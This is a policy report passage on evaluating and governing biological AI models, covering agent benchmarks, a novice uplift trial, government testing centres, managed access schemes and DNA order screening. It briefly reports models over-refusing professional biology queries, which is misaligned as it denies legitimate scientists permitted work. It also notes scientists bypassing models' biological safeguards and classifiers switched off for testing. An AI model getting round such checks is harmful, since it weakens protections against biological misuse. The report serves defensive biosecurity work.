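Tests of AI agents come closer to testing biological AI models, because the agent has to choose and operate one. In one part of a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues, seven agents answered questions, some abstract and some set in a design scenario, about which tool suits a given job. In the other part, they tried to navigate the published code of two biological tools, work out what information each needed, and carry out simple practice operations.

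SecureBio's agent benchmarks involve longer tasks. ABC-Bench covers design on a computer and laboratory work, and Mueller and Donoughe report that agents can increasingly do biosecurity-relevant tasks in both. ABLE tests whether agents can work with biological AI models. The agents used protein design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently across a design process with many steps. These results are for 2025 agents, and agents have since become much better at long tasks, so the inconsistency is a poor basis for a safety claim today.

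Agents also make it harder to decide who should do the testing. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to coordinate several biological tools across a whole project, from planning an experiment to improving the design after each result. EBRC wants evaluators to test such combinations directly. But the company that built the agent did not build the biological model, and the academic group that did may never have tried it with that agent. A government institute or a funder is better placed than either to test them together.

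### The trial with 153 novices

A trial with people can measure uplift, the help that AI gives someone beyond what they could do without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but not AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

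The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave participants safety training and a list of goals but no instructions for reaching them. The five tasks began with measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and went on to growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks represented the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know which group had produced each result.

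The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The other results were somewhat better for AI:

- In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.
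- The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI got in the way, to 2.62.

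AI may still have made a difference that the trial failed to detect. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It gives better evidence against a very large effect, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

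Participants' records suggest why models with high benchmark scores did not help them more. The models often supplied wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

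Hong and colleagues caution against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so their task was easier than a real project. But the models had no access to specialised biological tools, and both models and users have improved since. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

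A trial like this also takes too long to guide a decision about releasing a model. Two of the three companies released new models before the eight weeks were over, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Such a trial is best used as an occasional check on the cheaper tests. If models' scores on those tests rise year after year but novices in the laboratory barely improve, officials should give the scores less weight.

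### Adapting the tests to biological AI models

| Test | What it measures | Use for a biological AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Knowledge and reasoning | Possible if sequences replace questions and laboratory measurements serve as the answers |
| Refusal test | Whether the model declines harmful requests | None for the model itself |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether safeguards hold | Can test a filter on a hosted interface, or the effect of data exclusion |
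| Agent tasks | Whether an AI agent can operate the tool | Good, but the result applies to the pair |
| Trial with people | Uplift | Disputed, and probably more useful with skilled participants |

The developers of Evo 2 used the approach in the first row when they compared the model's predictions with measurements of how mutations affect proteins. No single test would suit every model, so EBRC suggests a common framework from which evaluators could build a specific test for each type of model. It also warns that current evaluations correlate poorly with what happens in living systems, so a model might pass because the test was inaccurate.

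Better measurements would help, but biosafety limits what evaluators can measure. Checking whether a model correctly predicts a dangerous trait requires laboratory data on that trait, and producing the data could be more hazardous than the model. Evaluators can often use a harmless organism instead. They then need a biosafety specialist to judge how far the result applies to dangerous organisms, and an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) to review any new experiment.

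EBRC wants the government to prioritize uplift tests for biological models as well. A trial with skilled participants would probably be more useful than one with novices, but Mueller and Donoughe call uplift for "super-experts" the most challenging thing to measure. Participants would be scarce, and the trial would need an unsolved problem, which makes it hard to define success in advance.

EBRC also proposes a hybrid review. The government would set capability thresholds for biological models, and a panel of AI researchers and biosecurity experts would examine any request for public money to build a model that might reach one. The panel could recommend safer design features, tests or other precautions, and the developer could publish the results with the model. The panel would only advise, though, and the plan would not cover privately funded models.

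### Company thresholds and the sharing of results

The large AI companies already have their own thresholds. Many have published safety frameworks in which they promise to test for biological abilities that could cause large-scale harm. EBRC describes setting a threshold as defining a level of ability and the security measures that should follow if a model reaches it. EBRC thinks biological models could have similar thresholds, though one written for protein models might not suit models of genomes or small molecules.

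Detailed test results on what a model does well could guide someone who wants to misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure, based on discussions among the Forum's member companies and outside experts.

| Tier | Who receives the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, an outline of the method, who took part, the main findings and the study's limits |
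| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Detailed accounts of the feared misuse, full methods and detailed interpretation |
| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

The right tier of disclosure can depend on the test result. Some experts think a developer who claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability should disclose more than usual, so that others can check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish only the overall level of risk. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders would then know the least about the most dangerous models.

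The tiers fit biological AI models less well. Under the Forum's proposal, information about a weakness can go to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Nobody can fix a weakness in copies of an open model that are already on other people's computers, and EBRC says evaluators need to consider what to do in such cases. A university's IBC must also post its minutes online, so if it reviewed a model, it would need a way to receive tier 2 information without publishing it.

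### The US centre

The US government's testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The current administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

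In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute asked the public how to assess chemical and biological AI models, reduce their misuse, and deal with several models working together. The government technology news site FedScoop quoted the notice's passage on agents "that can evade existing biosecurity measures". EBRC replied with advice. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked the institute to develop a standard suite of tests for capabilities of concern.

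The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan made the centre responsible for evaluating the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, with help from agencies with expertise in biology. It also told the centre to work with security agencies and research institutions to build evaluations and keep them up to date. The most advanced systems are mostly language models, but Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins centre argues in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that a very small number of biological models deserve the same attention. Hopkins proposes that officials choose these models by their training data, breadth, computing power and ability to work with other models, then approach the developers and offer to test the models.

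Like Pannu and colleagues, Hopkins favours putting pandemic risks first and adds that dozens of costly tests for lesser harms would be hard to sustain. CSIS recommends that the centre test the leading biological design tools, including non-commercial ones.

#### Expertise without a published review

The centre has prepared for this work. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a chemistry and biology team that evaluates "biomolecular prediction and design". In an earlier job notice, NIST sought someone to run national security evaluations of biological language models and design tools. It used a hiring procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates.

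Contractors supply more of the biological expertise. In October 2025 the centre chose Signature Science for an agreement worth up to $3 million to test both general-purpose and specialised biological models before release. SecureBio has a research contract. This arrangement is close to hybrid review because threat specialists and AI evaluators would work on the same model. However, neither group would decide whether the developer could release it.

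Yet the centre does not appear to have published a review of any biological AI model, and neither do its British and European counterparts. Its public evaluations include those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both Chinese general-purpose models. Hopkins points out that the safety evaluation of Evo 2 came from Pannu. Officials may have tested biological models without saying so. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models.

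The agreements Edwards reported, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, let government evaluators test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what a model can do separately from what it refuses to do. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. Google DeepMind also makes AlphaFold, so its agreement could in principle allow the centre to test a biological model. None of the three new partners is a university or non-profit institute, the kind of organisation that released Evo 2.

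FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the centre's most recent public product, DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with the centre. DualChem is a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. It tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average. The models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use, and their willingness to answer did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit. The government chose chemistry as the subject, but a Scale executive said the company could repeat the exercise in any field. Testing a biological AI model would, however, require something other than written questions.

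#### Money, independence and authority

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary. The centre cannot stop a release, and a developer could ignore a result it disliked. Voluntary testing works fairly well with large AI companies, which want good relations with the government and early warning of problems, but an academic group in a hurry to publish has less to gain from it.

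The centre is also small. It has seventeen assignments under the Action Plan and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. At the end of September 2026, its careers page showed no teams hiring. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

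Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. Critics fear that political considerations could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence.

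For biological AI models, the lack of published results is a more immediate problem than the change in reporting lines. Funders, university committees and DNA suppliers cannot act on results they never see. Publishing some test results in full would be unwise, but the Forum's first tier shows how much a tester can safely release. Even a short notice that the centre had examined a model, with a rough level of concern, would give these bodies information they could use.

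### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a toolkit for running AI evaluations. EBRC suggested expanding it to include tests for chemical and biological models. This would particularly help academic developers, who could run a standard test themselves without negotiating an agreement with a government. The most hazardous tests would have to stay out of a public toolkit, so Inspect would work better for clearing low-risk models than for judging the few that pose the most risk.

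The European Union goes further and legally requires some testing. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, must assess and reduce biological risks. The European Commission's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these requirements, and the EU AI Office oversees compliance.

Companies still have a lot of freedom in how they test. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that their methods, points of comparison and reports differ too much for regulators to compare. Most tests also concern the ordinary public version of a model, while versions for trusted users get less attention. Regulators know little about what companies do when a worrying result comes in. GovAI makes nine recommendations, with five priorities:

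- Test the versions that companies give to trusted users.
- Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release.
- Report how well safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse.
- Link each capability threshold to a named response.
- Report uplift in a standard format.

The fourth, which resembles what Pannu and colleagues recommend, would do most to turn testing into tiered review.

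The AI Office has hired outside biological expertise, as the US centre did. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) describes a six-part tender, with one part covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI, which includes SecureBio and GovAI, won that part. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, design new ones, compare models with human experts, and build the systems to run these evaluations (SecureBio, 2026).

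A few organisations write tests for both AI companies and the governments that oversee them. This is hard to avoid while so few people know both fields. The drawback, as Scale's policy head told FedScoop, is that models can overfit to widely distributed tests, scoring higher than their real ability warrants. The new tests are therefore likely to be more useful to the AI Office than the ready-made ones.

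It is doubtful whether any of this applies to biological AI models. Pannu and colleagues had already noted that the Act exempts models used only in scientific research. The Commission's guidelines are another obstacle, because they generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Evo 2 easily exceeds the compute threshold, but it generates DNA instead. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues that this conflicts with the Act itself, which mentions biological sequences in its criteria for identifying systemic risk.

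*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, by Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), examines how the rules apply to the protein model ESM3. They consider the Act's wording ambiguous and conclude that giving providers of ESM3 and similar models the same duties as the large AI companies would be desirable. The Commission could settle part of the question by revising its guidelines so that generating biological sequences counts. It should then set the threshold by capability as well as compute.

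## Managed access to design models

When testing reveals a worrying ability in a finished model, the developer can still limit who uses the model and how. The form of release matters as much as who gets access, because it determines what the developer can monitor or stop afterwards.

### What users can do with code, data and weights

Model builders in the life sciences usually call a model fully open source if its code, training data and weights are all public. Carter and Butchello treat these parts separately in NTI's framework for managed access because each gives a user different abilities.

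The code contains the model's architecture and algorithms. Other scientists can read it to judge what is new about the method, which may be enough for a journal. But the code can't produce a design until someone has trained the model.

A skilled user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can build a model that performs as well as the original. When the code and data are available, withholding the weights restricts access only if training costs more than most people can afford. Training Evo 2 plausibly does, but RFdiffusion took about 10,000 times less computation to train. If the training data are private, a developer can control the model by controlling access to the data.

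Anyone who has both the weights and the code has the finished model. They can remove any guardrails the developer built in and share copies with others.

A hosted interface keeps the weights with the host, which can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that even counting each user's queries would help, because the host could ask unusually heavy users for more proof of identity. A host can also screen inputs and outputs. For example, it could flag a request for designs related to a high-risk pathogen on a tool that people normally use for other things, and a person could then contact the user or block the result. Some interfaces let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, though the host then has to supervise the fine-tuning as well.

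Many of these methods are still underdeveloped, according to Carter and Butchello. Screening is limited because nobody can yet reliably predict from a new protein's sequence whether it is harmful. This is the main reason proposals for managed access put so much weight on who the user is.

### NTI's four levels and two forms of access

Carter and Butchello first held six interviews about existing arrangements with developers and funders who used managed access for biological data or tools, or were considering it. They then interviewed 15 more people about an early version of the framework, and circulated a full draft before an online workshop in September 2025. In all, more than 30 experts contributed. The framework draws on professional judgement and existing practice, not on trials of whether its checks would catch a dishonest applicant.

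The framework combines the four risk levels with two forms of access.

| Risk level | Full model (code, data and weights) | Hosted interface, with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the model | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the model | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the model |

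Above level 1, a developer who hosts the model can apply the checks for the level below. This is sensible because the host can make up for lighter vetting by supervising use. It also encourages developers to host, since they can reach more people with less paperwork.

The framework is stricter than current practice at the lower levels. A broad genome model such as Evo 2 resembles the example for level 2, or perhaps a higher level now that scientists have built phages designed with it. The framework would have required people to identify themselves before downloading the model's weights, which the developers released publicly.

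The framework allows even a level 4 model's weights to go to a vetted project, after which the developer can no longer monitor them. Carter and Butchello would use licences to limit the risk. An ordinary open-source licence is enough at level 1. At level 2, users could share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they could not share it at all. Developers could ask users to sign the licence instead of clicking to accept it, or keep the weights on a protected system that prevents downloads, much like the secure environments proposed for the most sensitive pathogen data. The protected system seems better for level 4, because a licence can't physically stop users from sharing the weights and the developer may never learn that someone has broken it.

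#### What the host checks

The checks accumulate, so a user at a higher step must also pass the earlier ones.

| Who may have access | What the host checks |
|---|---|
| Identifiable, legitimate users | An email address or phone number, checked automatically; a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological models, such as an institutional email address, membership or a reasonable explanation; a website if the host does not know the group |
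| The same, with a reason to use the model | Identity, by phone, video call or government ID; a place in the scientific community, such as publications, conference attendance, an ORCID record (a researcher's online identifier) or a company with a relevant mission; training on preventing misuse, if a course exists |
| The same, with a specific project | Grant documents; the institution's support for the project or oversight of it; a conversation with someone else there who knows the plans |

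Carter and Butchello adapted these steps from the customer checks that DNA suppliers use. For their riskiest orders, suppliers often also ask for a signature from the institution's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello think lighter checks are reasonable for a model because it provides no physical material, but they suggest extra oversight where the model also controls laboratory equipment.

As a result, the framework has clear tiers but only a small role for biosafety staff. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) could supply the evidence of institutional oversight at level 4, but a host could accept a grant letter instead. A host that wanted hybrid review could require the committee's opinion at level 4, where there should be few applicants.

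### Three applicants for a level 3 model

NTI's example of a level 3 model is one that designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that can evade existing immunity. A university group, an independent researcher and a start-up might all want to use it.

| Applicant | For the hosted interface | For the weights, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| University group | A working university email address | A video call or government ID; publications or an ORCID record; a reason for using the model; training, if available |
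| Independent researcher | A working email address or phone number, and membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of an affiliation | A video call or government ID; publications, conference attendance or another convincing link to science; a reason for using the model; training, if available |
| Start-up | A company email address, and a website if the host does not know the company | A video call or government ID; public evidence that the company works in a relevant field; a reason for using the model; training, if available |

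All of them would also have to accept a licence that forbids passing the weights on.

The university group would have little trouble getting access to the interface and only slightly more getting the weights. It would run into difficulty when a new student joins, because the framework describes checks on users but does not specify whether a laboratory head who has passed them may give the student a copy of the weights.

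A young company may have no publications and a website that reveals almost nothing, because it doesn't want to alert competitors. The host would have to accept the company's explanation or turn the company away. Independent researchers are in the weakest position, especially if they have no group to point to. Carter and Butchello allow hosts to use good-faith judgement in such cases, which helps honest outsiders but could also let persuasive dishonest ones gain access.

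The interface may be enough for all three. A group that only wants candidate designs for its experiments doesn't need the weights, but one that wants to study how the model works probably does.

### Asking institutions to vouch for their researchers

A host that vets every user itself has to judge strangers from documents. In *Know Your Scientist*, Jonathan Feldman, Tal Feldman and Annie Anton propose leaving most of the vetting to institutions that already know the users. They base the proposal on "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify customers' identities and monitor their transactions for signs of money laundering.

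A researcher would apply through their university, company or institute. The institution would confirm the researcher's identity, role and purpose, then vouch for them to the host. The host would decide which institutions to trust, perhaps by asking whether they have an institutional biosafety committee or a good record of following the rules, and would require more for riskier models. Anyone on a government sanctions or terrorism list would be refused. An independent researcher would need an institution to sponsor them and accept responsibility for supervising the work.

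The host would then compare each user's activity with their stated plans. Feldman and colleagues give the example of an influenza vaccine researcher whose designs may well resemble viral proteins. This would raise a flag, but a reviewer would see that the designs fit the project and let the work continue. If someone who had applied to study mitochondrial genomes produced the same designs, the mismatch would lead to a closer review. The host would also look for patterns that build up over months. A person would decide whether to suspend an account.

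The declared purpose gives a reviewer something to compare the designs with, which a filter that receives only sequences does not have.

The main penalty would be loss of access. An institution that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access for all its staff, and hosts would share lists of excluded people so that they could not move to another platform. Feldman and colleagues point out that hosts could start immediately through their terms of service, without a new law. Funders could later make such vetting a condition of grants, and a federal agency could vet individual users of the most dangerous models.

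Shared lists would make the penalty serious, but they would also spread mistakes. If one host wrongly excluded a scientist, that scientist could lose access to much of the field. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host. They also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of possible risk. That seems unfair, because a university lawyer might refuse any outsider to avoid liability.

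A university knows whether a person is on its staff and whether their laboratory follows the rules, but it may have nobody who can judge whether a project needs a particular model. Its confirmation is therefore good evidence of a researcher's identity but weaker evidence of their need for the model. For a level 3 model, a host could reasonably accept a university's confirmation in place of an identity check and still ask the researcher how they plan to use the model.

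### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccine development around the world. It is designing an AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, to help with every stage from tracking pathogens to preparing a vaccine for regulators. The platform's AI agents would plan and carry out tasks using many datasets and biological models.

Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe tiered access in which riskier datasets and tools require stricter verification. CEPI would use the same system to protect patient records, human genomes and companies' confidential data. People who need the full platform would sign legal agreements with CEPI or its partners, and those agreements would also serve as biosecurity assurances.

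CEPI can rely on contracts because it funds or works with many of the platform's likely users. The developer of a popular protein model has no such relationship with the thousands of people who might download it. The platform also needs safeguards after users get access, because an AI agent could combine tools that are harmless separately. CEPI plans risk assessments of the models it includes, strong data security, and a separate AI agent that would monitor the platform and flag possible misuse. RAND is helping CEPI identify how someone might misuse the platform and which precautions should come first.

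In an outbreak, the platform would have to admit new users quickly. CEPI wants to define clear, objective criteria for admitting them in advance, which is better than having a committee improvise during an emergency. The platform does not exist yet. Carter and Olsen write that technical development is just beginning, and they expect the details to change.

CEPI's design closely resembles NTI's, but the two organisations may not have developed their designs independently. Sarah Carter co-wrote both descriptions and advises CEPI on biosecurity, and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio supports both projects.

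### Older arrangements that already work

Several well-known resources already use parts of these schemes. Google DeepMind lets anyone use AlphaFold 3 for non-commercial purposes through a hosted server, and since late 2024 it has let people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation download the weights. The start-up in the earlier example could therefore use neither the server nor the weights for its commercial work, however safe that work was. EvolutionaryScale similarly hosts ESM3 and offers the smaller ESM3-open for academic research. Commercial interests and security both favour limits in these cases, so the cases do not show what a company would do if limiting access for security meant losing customers.

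Access to human genome data has been formally vetted for longer. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data, has an access committee that oversees applications and makes sure that users are "bona fide researchers". Some experts want similar controls on models trained on such data. GISAID, a database of influenza and other pathogen sequences, only requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms, which is close to NTI's lowest check. Both examples suggest that biologists will accept registration when they want the resource and understand the reason.

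The closest precedent for sensitive AI research comes from Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Microsoft and its partners studied weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders and concluded that some of their data and tools could help someone evade screening. They arranged with IBBIS to provide tiered access to the sensitive materials, and *Science* accepted this arrangement and published the paper.

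Carter and Butchello also describe a US national laboratory that varies access by type of resource. It has published some datasets and tools in full and plans to share its generative design systems with vetted collaborators. Outsiders can use systems that feed laboratory results back into a model only on site and under direct supervision. Few universities could afford this arrangement, but it suits the small number of systems that can both design and test.

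### Access schemes introduced in 2026

Large AI companies run the most developed new schemes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a language model specialised for biology and drug discovery that can also use scientific tools and databases. OpenAI opened it in April to approved business customers in the United States. Applicants had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit use to approved staff. In September, OpenAI extended the scheme to eligible organisations worldwide.

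OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a guide for applicants, describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, while Research gives access to more capable versions and requires separate approval. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users. As in NTI's table, closer supervision makes up for lighter vetting. In both tiers, an approved organisation may not offer the model to outsiders through its own products.

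OpenAI has a separate scheme for its mainstream models. According to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations must provide extra information about themselves and their planned work. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) says the company is also giving trusted researchers its latest systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures.

While a managed access scheme is still being set up, slow vetting can be as restrictive as a refusal, even for users nobody suspects of misuse. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable models were blocking professional biology and drug development queries because of the risk of misuse, so biologists had to use the Opus models instead. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that the company was working with the US government on an access programme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants.

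Progress has been slower for biological AI models from universities and non-profit institutes. When NTI published the framework in January, it said it would "explore the possibility" of a platform to demonstrate managed access. Weeks later, Yassif wrote that NTI would define clearer risk tiers and work with partners to develop the platform. The platform does not appear to have opened yet.

### Who pays

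A host has to pay for computing, build and maintain the interface, help users when something goes wrong, and have staff to check applications. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello that legal fees for licences were a burden, and several wanted standard licences they could copy. Carter and Butchello also interviewed national laboratories, which already had the money, lawyers and computers.

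Large AI companies can recover these costs from customers or absorb them. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, for instance, offers sponsored access to trusted developers of defences against biological threats. A university laboratory's grant usually ends while people are still using its model. The laboratory could set up a registration page for a level 2 model fairly easily, but might struggle to keep the page running after the student who built it leaves. Levels 3 and 4 would be harder still, because someone has to assess applicants for as long as the model is available.

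A shared platform is the best way to provide managed access. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap hosting to developers who follow suitable access rules. NTI had already argued that government should pay for such platforms, naming the National Science Foundation and NIH. Its argument appears in workshop slides that the National Academies published as *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025). A funder that makes managed access a condition of a grant should cover the cost.

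Hugging Face, a website that hosts many kinds of AI model, can already make users register and accept a licence before they download one. This would cover much of what level 2 requires, although the laboratory would still have to check users' affiliations.

Government funding could deter some users. Interviewees warned that scientists abroad might not trust a platform run by a US agency, and that some researchers might not want to identify themselves for fear of funding cuts or intimidation over their research interests. An international body such as CEPI may be better suited to running a platform for users in many countries, though it would still have to deal with export controls.

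### Researchers in poorer countries

Checks on whether users are legitimate tend to favour people at famous, well-funded institutions. A scientist at a new institute in a poorer country may have no recognised email domain and few publications, even if they are studying a local outbreak. The "know your customer" proposal could make this worse, because a host might trust only institutions that resemble American ones.

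A hosted model with a free, simple interface and light checks might reach more scientists than an open release. Carter and Butchello point out that open weights are of little use to someone without the computers or programming skill to run them. A simple interface can remove the need for both, but it would have to be free or cheap, and it would not help a group that needs to adapt the weights.

Groups that want fair access disagree about how to achieve it. CEPI wants objective criteria, which protect applicants from a reviewer's prejudice. Several of NTI's interviewees wanted flexibility, and one wanted a person to read each application instead of leaving the decision to software. At a workshop that CEPI and the World Health Organization's African office held in Nairobi in March 2026, participants said decisions about who counts as a trusted user should depend on context and be overseen by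 representative bodies. A host could satisfy most of these demands by publishing several acceptable kinds of evidence, letting a person consider unusual cases, and offering a quick appeal.

Current company schemes fall short of this. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories covers only universities in the United States. Universities elsewhere have to apply under a business agreement, which a small public health laboratory may be unable to get.

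### Whether others can check the results

Scientists need to repeat one another's work, and many journals and funders require authors to publish their data and tools. One national laboratory told Carter and Butchello that keeping its epidemic model closed had severely limited where it could publish. Such limits do the most harm to young researchers who need publications.

Managed access can meet part of the objection. A platform could give peer reviewers the full model even if ordinary users get only the interface. Carter and Butchello want hosts to accept replication and further development as legitimate reasons for access. Journals could also run or support platforms. But a reader who repeats a study through an interface depends on the host to keep the same version of the model running for years. Any platform that wants journals' support should promise to preserve the versions that published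 papers used.

### Open models and dishonest users

Managed access cannot restrict models whose weights are already public. It also achieves little if a model of similar ability is freely available, because anyone who fails the checks can use that one. Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme does not work for open models, and suggest that the government use grant conditions or export controls to keep the most capable future models behind an interface. This would slow the spread of dangerous abilities, though developers in other countries could still publish their models' weights.

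Vetting is also less effective against some people than others. Feldman and colleagues expect it to deter individuals acting alone, but a government could set up a front institution, and a genuine employee could misuse a model slowly enough to avoid attention. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that working scientists had bypassed its models' biological safeguards, although, as the Congressional Research Service notes, it did not assert that they intended harm. Affiliation checks are meant to admit working scientists, so their conduct is a reason to keep monitoring users after approval. A company that hosts its models may notice such behaviour.

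For open models, developers can try to build a safeguard into the weights. *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) introduced watermarks for AI-generated biology, which are hidden signals that software can detect later. According to Ifeng's *A Milestone in Biosecurity* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google DeepMind adjusted a small part of AlphaFold 3 so that every structure it predicts carries the signal, whoever runs the model. A separate method marks protein sequences by subtly steering the choice of amino acids. In laboratory tests against three target proteins, marked designs worked about as well as unmarked ones.

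NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio as a technical proof of concept, and Carter and Butchello count watermarks among the guardrails that people can remove from a fully open model. A missing watermark also proves little, since natural proteins and designs from other models do not have one. Watermarking is more useful for confirming that a design came from a model with safeguards, which could help a DNA supplier decide how closely to examine an order.

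## Screening DNA orders by what the sequence does

A design from a biological AI model becomes physical when someone makes the DNA that encodes it. Most laboratories order that DNA from a company, which can check the design before shipping. The check is the same whether the design came from an open model, a hosted model or a person using no model. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse.

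The supplier has less information than a model's host does. It receives a sequence and the customer's details, but usually no record of how the customer arrived at the design.

### How a supplier checks an order

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be misused. Private organisations had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, and the US government issued its first guidance in 2010. Many of the larger suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common protocol for checking sequences and customers.

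The supplier's software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which come mainly from regulated pathogens and toxins. If the closest match is a sequence of concern, the software flags the order for an expert to examine. Otherwise, the supplier can clear the order. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) calls this a rule-out test because it is meant to establish with high confidence that an order is safe.

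Customer checks are already tiered. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent American, British, international and industry rules and finds that they largely agree. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, they should also verify that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for the sequence.

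Screening practice varies more than the rules do. In June 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, ordered DNA containing fragments of viral genomes, which it uses to make reference materials for diagnostic tests. The supplier flagged the order and asked for more information, so NIST sent the same order to other companies to see how they would respond. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that nine of twelve orders led to some follow-up and three did not. In those three cases, the supplier may have skipped the check, judged the sequence safe, or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer, but a customer can't easily tell which of these happened.

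NIST also runs a monthly test that suppliers can take. Each test set has 1,000 sequences, of which 200 should raise a flag, 200 should not, and 600 are ungraded. As of July 2026, the median supplier flagged 96.75 percent of the 200 sequences that should raise a flag, missing six or seven. The pass mark is 95 percent.

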